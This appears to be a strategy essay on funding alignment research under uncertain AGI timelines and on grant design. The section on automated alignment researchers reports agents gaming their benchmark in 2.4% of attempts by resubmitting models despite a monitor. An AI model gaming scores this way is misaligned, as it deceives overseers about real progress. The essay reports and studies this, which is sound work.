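The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks people trying to reduce existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within ten years. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he argues people should also work on what would help if it takes 20 or 50 years.

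In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen and Demski (2025) debated the forecasts behind this disagreement. Benson-Tilsen argued that a very capable mind probably requires several deep ideas about how to learn and think. In his view, evolution found such ideas through an enormous search, and people have found few of them. He argued that good performance on many tasks doesn't show that AI companies have found the rest, so forecasts should be spread over a long period. He put the chance that the companies' work at the time would lead to AGI by 2030 at less than 4%.

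Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI's agent foundations team, put the chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50%. Demski argued that AI companies had already made two large changes to how they train models, first by using human ratings and later by rewarding correct reasoning, and could make more. Demski also argued that they don't need a fully creative AI, because one that does the laborious parts of AI research would let people come up with new ideas faster.

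Some of the 2025 evidence is now out of date. Demski reported that models asked to prove a new theorem usually wrote something plausible that contained a basic logical mistake. Both sides agreed that models did badly on truly novel tasks. AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics. This weakens Benson-Tilsen's case, though his main claim was about the ability to originate concepts, which solving a stated problem doesn't necessarily require.

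Demski also admitted that his forecasts had depended on who he had talked to most recently. His median was decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen and a few years away after talking with Kokotajlo. A funder should probably not stake everything on such an unstable forecast.

Uncertainty about h gives a ten-year agenda a better chance of finishing in time than the average h would suggest. Suppose a funder thinks h is equally likely to be 5% or 40%. The agenda's chance is 60% in the first case and 0.6% in the second, which averages to about 30%. At a constant h of 22.5%, the average of the two values, the chance would be only 8%. The same uncertainty raises a three-year agenda's chance only from 47% to 54%.

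Nearly all of that 30% comes from the slow case. Demski gives a reason to expect something like this split. Companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing at the recent pace much beyond 2030. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, the chance that it arrives in any given year should therefore drop sharply.

A funder could wait to see which case is true before paying for slow work. In this example, waiting three years would cut the ten-year agenda's chance in the slow case from 60% to 51%, a fairly small loss, and would avoid wasting money in the fast case. But by then some researchers will have taken other jobs, and new people will need years to learn the subject, so a small continuing program may be cheaper than starting again.

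It is also hard to tell which kind of work is neglected. Benson-Tilsen thinks too few people are preparing for long timelines, while Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind thinks its field has plenty of people who prefer open-ended science. Both could be right about different parts of alignment research.

### Buying more time

Christiano wants companies to pause progress on frontier AI algorithms until their security and alignment are ready. MIRI wants governments to suspend the most advanced AI research. Benson-Tilsen thinks everyone should immediately stop trying to build AGI, even though he doubts anyone will succeed soon. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

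A lasting slowdown would help patient research more than quick research. If it cut h, the yearly risk of running out of time, from 20% to 10%, a ten-year agenda's chance of finishing in time would roughly triple, from 11% to 35%, while a three-year agenda's would rise from 51% to 73%. A single two-year pause, with no risk during it and 20% a year afterward, would multiply both chances by about 1.6, so it wouldn't shift the balance toward patient research.

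Funders of slow theoretical work therefore have a particular interest in a lasting slowdown, but they can't assume they will get one. They could reasonably give more to long agendas as a slowdown becomes more likely. Funding both the theory and the campaign for a slowdown also makes sense, since each is worth more if the other succeeds.

### Handing unfinished work to AI

The calculations so far give an unfinished agenda no value. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that it does have value, because future AI researchers could take it over. Even a very incomplete agenda gives them something to work on that human researchers have judged important. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study.

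In the comments on Nesov's essay, Davidmanheim agreed and added that superintelligence could still be far away after the first general AI, and that aligning the first systems might not solve the problem for later ones. Charbel-Raphaël disagreed, accepting that giving a future AI a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than giving it nothing, but asking how much better, and at what cost. He estimated that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful.

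Suppose that h is 20% and an unfinished agenda is worth a tenth as much as a finished one. The ten-year result then has to be 2.9 times as valuable as the three-year one, instead of 4.8 times. If AI could do enough of the remaining work to make an unfinished agenda worth 70% of a finished one, the ten-year result would have to be only 1.2 times as valuable, and the deadline would hardly matter. So how much more valuable the ten-year result must be depends heavily on how much of an agenda AI can complete after people have started it.

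### What AI has done with well-posed problems

AI can now solve many open problems in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released solutions to problems from most broad areas of the field. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 major open problems and got results on 372. It fully solved 63% of those and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

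With more computing, AI can solve harder problems. Patel notes that AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners protested against AI companies' approach to mathematics but agreed that AI can solve major outstanding problems in many fields.

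Most of the 372 results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture with a single example. This matters for theoretical alignment work because a guarantee about how a learning system behaves has to be a general proof.

A theorist with a precisely stated conjecture may therefore be able to do in days what would once have taken years, although at that modest budget the model got no result on about nine problems in ten. An attempt still costs so little that a funder should expect theorists to try AI before asking for three years to prove something by hand.

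AI has already sped up some theory meant for alignment. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how Resolution, an AI safety start-up, used agents to check a major theorem about the resolution of singularities. The theorem is part of the foundation of singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a network's training problem affects what it learns. The agents took about a week and about $135,000 to turn the proof into about 600,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Resolution has since used the result to extend parts of the theory.

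But the agents worked from a 112-page plan that a researcher had first written with them. It was divided into tiny steps and closely followed published proofs. So the case shows AI doing years of careful labor on a question that people had already answered, but not finding the right question to work on.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the clearest test of AI doing alignment research. Teams of five AI agents worked on one measurable failure at a time, such as deception or flattering the user's beliefs. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a small open model, and used the scores to improve the next attempt. Each run lasted up to 48 hours.

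The agents reduced all ten failures, and their best methods also worked on a test they hadn't seen and on larger models. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one of seven failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

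Chen and colleagues also tested something close to Nesov's argument. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so starting from a specific human suggestion had no detectable benefit.

The written record of earlier research seems to have mattered more. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' literature review from a run on flattery, the agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement, down from 29%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. But the agents clearly followed what they read. In 98% of their methods for flattery, the model trained on its own non-flattering answers, an approach that built on a 2023 paper. If later AI researchers behave the same way, they will be much more likely to continue an agenda that people have written up than one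 that nobody started.

These results all came from problems with a score. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark, and say the results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automating such research is more dangerous because people may not notice the AI's mistakes. Even with a score and a monitor, the agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier result. Someone checking a theory of what it means for an AI to be honest has no score to check it against, and could accept a persuasive wrong answer.

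### When the hard part is posing the problem

Two of the agendas in the last section still depend on someone finding the right statement of the problem. Nobody has precisely stated ARC's problem of detecting when a system does well for the wrong reasons, or shown that the concepts people care about meet the conditions of Wentworth's theorem. Until someone does, an automated prover can't do much with either agenda.

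Mathematicians recognize the difference between proving a theorem and developing the concepts it depends on. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis describes one of his best theorems as surprisingly easy to prove once he had the preliminaries right. The hard part was finding the right definitions. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Litt imagines a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls, though he doesn't predict it.

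Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, finds very little evidence that current AI systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel replies that these systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less than mathematics does. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or models smarter, and it can find out by trying it.

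Patel's reply gives good reason to expect rapid AI progress, but it is bad news for the slower alignment agendas. If AI is best at problems with a clear score, it will do more to speed up the building of powerful systems than the search for a good definition of alignment. Chen and colleagues worry that practical alignment work could also progress more slowly than capability work, because some alignment failures may appear only after days of activity, while feedback on capability is easier to get.

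As a rough example, suppose an agenda would take ten years without AI, and that AI makes solving stated problems ten times as fast but doesn't help with stating them. The same AI may also bring the deadline closer, so the table shows the chance of finishing in time at two values of h.

| Agenda | Years needed | h = 20% | h = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI help | 10 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 3 years of stating problems, 7 of solving | 3.7 | 44% | 15% |
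| 7 years of stating problems, 3 of solving | 7.3 | 20% | 2% |

If AI help comes with a doubling of h, the agenda solved mostly by proof has a 15% chance, slightly better than the 11% it had without AI at h = 20%. The agenda that is mostly about finding the right question is much worse off, at 2%.

AI may soon be good at posing problems too. Patel's forecast for 2030 covers every field, including alignment. But a system that can work out what alignment should mean is probably close to the kind of system that people need to align, and they would have to decide whether to trust its answer. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want human mathematicians to concentrate on understanding, judgment and vision as AI produces more of the results. Alignment has a further reason to keep some people who can judge a proposed definition, since the AI that proposes it may be the one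 the definition is supposed to constrain.

A funder who accepts this would pay people to turn vague questions into questions whose answers can be checked, and leave more of the proving to AI. ARC's question of whether an algorithm can beat random sampling already has that form.

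## How can a funder tolerate failure without funding dead ends?

A funder that pays people to turn vague questions into precise ones may have nothing to check for a year or more. If it is too willing to wait, it will also fund dead ends. It has to decide when the first binding review happens, what reviewers judge, who reviews, what happens after a rejection, and how much of the budget goes to long-term work. All of these decisions work better if researchers believe the funder is willing to stop a project.

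### Why a funder that can't stop attracts weak projects

Economists say a project has a soft budget constraint when its funder can't hold it to the original budget. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that this can happen even if the funder acts sensibly at every step. In their model, a good project takes one period and a poor one takes two. Applicants know which kind they have, but the funder, a bank, finds out only after making the first loan.

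Suppose a poor project takes two periods, each costing $1 million, and returns $1.4 million after the cost of supervising it. It loses $600,000 overall, so the bank would never knowingly start one. But once the bank has spent the first million, spending a second brings in $1.4 million, so it finishes the project. People with poor projects apply because they expect this.

One solution is to split the money between two banks, so that the first has nothing left to lend in the second period. The second bank wants a share of the return and can't see how well the first has supervised the project, so the first gains less from supervising and does less of it. If that lowers the return to $900,000, nobody will pay for the second period. People with poor projects then don't apply for loans, because in the model an abandoned project leaves them worse off than no project.

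The drawback is that someone with an excellent slow project may not be able to finish it either, and will choose a modest quick one instead. Dewatripont and Maskin found that a market can settle on either small lenders and short projects or large lenders and long ones, and that the latter can be better for everyone.

A charity may find it especially hard to stop funding a poor project. In the soft budget-constraint model, a lender refinances poor projects even more readily if it cares about the borrower's benefit as well as its own profit. Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, noted that a reputation for toughness might deter weak projects, but that the models assume it doesn't.

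Exploratory researchers often don't know at the start whether their project is weak, so a credible threat to stop funding would screen out fewer bad projects than it does in the model. It would also discourage some good ones, as Manso's theory predicts. The model probably fits the end of a grant better, when the researcher knows much more than the funder about whether another year would help.

### When should the first binding review come?

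On Nintil, Ricón proposes setting milestones further apart when progress is harder to judge. A funder could review a well-defined project every month, but might set the first milestone for harder work one to three years after the start. Reviews should also be less frequent if they are expensive or researchers don't trust the reviewers to be fair. For an exploration that needs five years, Ricón suggests an assessment after two and a half.

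Donald Braben, who ran a funding program called Venture Research, argues for more patience by citing Max Planck, who took about 20 years after his PhD to reach the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts. Ricón replies that Planck didn't spend those years on one problem, and could have worked towards the idea through a series of ordinary grants. That is plausible, but Planck's earlier papers seem not to have been highly regarded, so his reviewers would have had to be fairly generous.

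Under Ricón's rule, applicants could gain time by claiming that nobody can judge their progress, so the funder should set the dates itself after asking people who have done similar work.

### What should reviewers judge?

Reviewers who judge only results will stop slow work too soon, while those who judge how ready a project is will favor well-studied subjects. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine a researcher who wants to know how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. The researcher has no established dataset or agreed measure of success, so the first year might go into making the research possible. A rival who studies an English-language system already has data and early results. If readiness keeps determining who gets funded, researchers will keep neglecting the smaller language because they neglected it before. Alignment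 problems that nobody has stated precisely have the same disadvantage.

A funder can also judge the person rather than the project. NIH's MIRA grants, for example, no longer ask for specific goals, according to the National Academies' *Experimental Approaches to Improving Research Funding Programs* (2024). This avoids judging unfinished work, but it is harder to do fairly for people with a short record.

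Ricón would have reviewers judge the quality of the search when results aren't due yet. A literature review and a failed experiment that ruled out a hypothesis could make for a good first year. But someone can search carefully for a decade where there is nothing to find, so a funder should limit how many reviews a project can pass on the quality of its search alone.

Funders can also check whether they tolerate failure. *Unusual social processes that could be (or are being) trialled today* describes a "failure audit", in which a program manager loses their job if too few grants fail. It points out that in 2018 the European Research Council described most of its work as high-risk while reporting that 79% of projects had achieved a breakthrough or major advance. A strict failure quota would tempt managers to fund hopeless projects, but publishing the failure rate would be useful.

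The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas program tells applicants that it accepts failure. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that about a quarter of its grantees said they had missed their original aims. Some of the failures still led to new methods or collaborations, which most monitoring systems don't count. These grants last two years at most, so a failure costs less than it would in a longer program.

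### Who should judge?

Most agencies average their reviewers' scores. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) explains that averaging makes novel ideas less likely to win funding because reviewers tend to disagree about them. A "golden ticket" lets one panelist fund a proposal that the others rated poorly. This protects unusual ideas but also lets a panelist indulge a personal enthusiasm. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), which uses public records of a scientific review process, favors funding the proposals that narrowly missed out.

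Applicants can also judge one another's proposals. The Volkswagen Foundation had both applicants and an ordinary panel judge the same 140 proposals, as the Research on Research Institute's *The Metascience Lab* (2025) reports. The panel chose 11 and the applicants chose 10, and 3 proposals were on both lists. Picking at random would have produced about 0.8 matches, so the two methods agreed more than chance would predict, but most of the winners still depended on who was judging.

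A funder could therefore require two independent panels to agree before it stops a project. Suppose each panel stops 40% of the projects that would have succeeded and 80% of those that would have failed. If their errors are independent, together they stop only 16% of the successes, but also only 64% of the failures. In the earlier portfolio example, this raises the expected number of breakthroughs from 0.42 to 0.45, not counting the cost of the second panel. The gain would be smaller if the panels shared prejudices.

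### What happens after a negative decision?

Ending funding immediately saves the most money, but it gives researchers a reason to hide bad news. A phase-down like HHMI's makes it safer for them to be honest. But if the phase-down is too generous, it removes the deterrent in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, because people with weak projects will apply just to get it.

A compromise is to pay for six months, ask for a written account of what failed, and let the researcher propose a different project on equal terms. The new proposal may be the old project with a new title, so the funder should ask the panel that stopped the first project to check. The written account needn't harm the researcher's career. Most of the Austrian grantees reported no difficulty publishing, even when their hypotheses had proved wrong.

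### How should a funder split its budget?

A funder has reason to split its budget between grants that can be stopped early and grants with long review horizons, because reviewers can judge some projects sooner than others. A proposed monitoring tool might suit the first kind of grant, and a new theory of honesty the second. If all projects were alike, the funder should put all its money into whichever policy produced more breakthroughs per dollar. No study shows how much of the budget each kind of grant should get.

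The patient part will tend to grow, because each project's researchers can make a reasonable case for one more year. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the bank keeps lending to poor projects only because it has money left to lend. A funder could therefore promise most of next year's budget to new projects in advance, so that projects seeking extensions would have to compete for the rest.

Another drawback of putting everything into long grants is that it leaves nothing to compare them with. Britain's science minister, Chris McDonald, said in September 2026 that he wanted "a smaller number of bigger, longer-term investments" (Times Higher Education's *Science minister* (2026)). If the whole system changed at once, it would be hard to tell whether the change had helped.

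### A three-year theoretical project

Suppose two researchers ask for $300,000 a year for three years. They want to know when a model that honestly answers questions people can check will also honestly answer questions people can't. They first need a definition of honesty precise enough to prove things about.

| Month | Can the review end the grant? | What a reviewer should see | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
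| 6 | No | Several possible definitions, a counterexample for each one rejected, and a list of findings that would make the team give up | One favorite definition that nobody has tried to break |
| 18 | Yes | A conjecture precise enough for an outsider to refute, and an account of what each failed attempt ruled out | Definitions that keep changing for no stated reason |
| 36 | Yes | A theorem for a simple case with a test on a small trained network, or a proof that the approach can't work | Another promising conjecture and a request for more time |

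The project can pass at month 18 without proving anything, but by then the team should have published its conjecture and had an AI system try to prove it. If there is a 20% chance each year that time runs out, a result at month 18 has a 72% chance of arriving in time, compared with 51% at month 36.

If two panels agree to stop the project at month 18, it will cost $600,000 in total, including a six-month phase-down, and the funder will save $300,000. At month 36, searching well is no longer enough to continue the project. A proof that the approach can't work would count as a success, because it would spare other people the attempt, but it would still end the project.

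### How large would a trial of grant length have to be?

Ricón cites a survey by the National Science Foundation (NSF), another large US funder, in which 96% of grantees thought longer grants should help them pursue high-risk ideas. Myers and Tham's survey found little sign of this on average. A randomized trial could show whether longer grants have this effect.

Suppose 5% of three-year grants lead to a breakthrough, and a funder wants to know whether seven-year grants raise that to 10%. The number of grants it needs in each group is

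(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To detect a smaller rise, to 7.5%, the trial would need nearly 1,500 grants in each group.

Alignment funders could hardly run this alone. Even at $900,000 each, 860 grants would cost about $775 million, more than 50 times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in its four grants. NIH could do it much more easily, because when Azoulay wrote the teaching case, it was giving new investigators enough R01s to fill both groups in under six months.

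The funder should choose the researchers first, assign the grant lengths at random, and only then ask for detailed plans. Otherwise the trial would miss any effect of grant length on what people propose. The funder should also count researchers whose grants ended early, and credit the short grants with any breakthroughs that the saved money paid for. Novel work can take nine years to overtake other work in citations, so a trial that began in 2027 might not give a clear answer until the late 2030s.

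Existing trials are far smaller, and they compare funding with no funding. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, followed 88 researchers in New Zealand for an average of 3.8 years after a lottery among shortlisted applicants. It found no clear effect on publications or citations. The Moore Foundation compared 16 physicists who received five-year grants of $1.25 million with 8 who didn't, assigning some of them at random, and also found no benefit in citations. A group of 24 people would be expected to produce only about two breakthroughs at breakthrough rates of 5–10%.

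### Is anyone planning such a trial?

No trial of grant length seems to be planned or under way. Myers (2023), in *Experimentation at NIH*, listed grant length among the questions NIH could answer with experiments. The Institute for Progress's *Science Agencies Need Metascience Units* (2026) again proposed testing longer grants. It also reported that NIH was setting up an office for economic research on its own funding, and that NSF had requested money for a unit to run experiments on how it funds science.

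Funders are mostly testing how they choose proposals. *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders* (Stafford, 2026) describes work on lotteries, review by fellow applicants, and whether staff can predict which proposals are least likely to succeed. The project closest to this section's question in UKRI's *Metascience Research Grants Successful Projects* (2025) is a University of Sussex study comparing funding people with funding projects.

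Britain could host a trial of grant length. Its Metascience Unit, which studies how to fund and organize research, has £49 million for 2026 to 2030, according to UKRI's *UK Metascience Unit*. That could pay to run the trial if ordinary research budgets funded the grants. But awards in UKRI's 2026 competition for research on AI's effects on science last only 6 to 24 months, far too short to follow breakthroughs. J-PAL's *SfPI Rolling RFP*, a call for randomized trials of science policy, offers up to $500,000 per trial, which might cover the analysis but not the grants.

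### What could a smaller trial measure?

A smaller trial could test whether longer grants change what researchers attempt. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) scores education proposals by how far their text is from that of earlier funded proposals. A funder could calculate a similar score as soon as the plans arrived. If longer grants raised the score by half a standard deviation, about 63 grants in each group would be enough to detect the change, and several alignment funders might manage that many together.

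Later, the funder could check how many teams had changed direction and how widely their results varied. The Austrian program's projects varied more in citations than the same funder's conventional grants. The trial should also report results for early-career researchers separately. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a study of European Research Council grants in which early-career winners were more likely than unsuccessful applicants to do risky research, but there was no such effect among advanced researchers.

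More novel plans wouldn't necessarily lead to more breakthroughs, and researchers could game a text-based score as easily as a citation-based one. The funder would need experts to read a sample of the plans without knowing the grant length. If seven-year terms didn't change what researchers proposed, the main remaining argument for them would be that they let slow projects finish.
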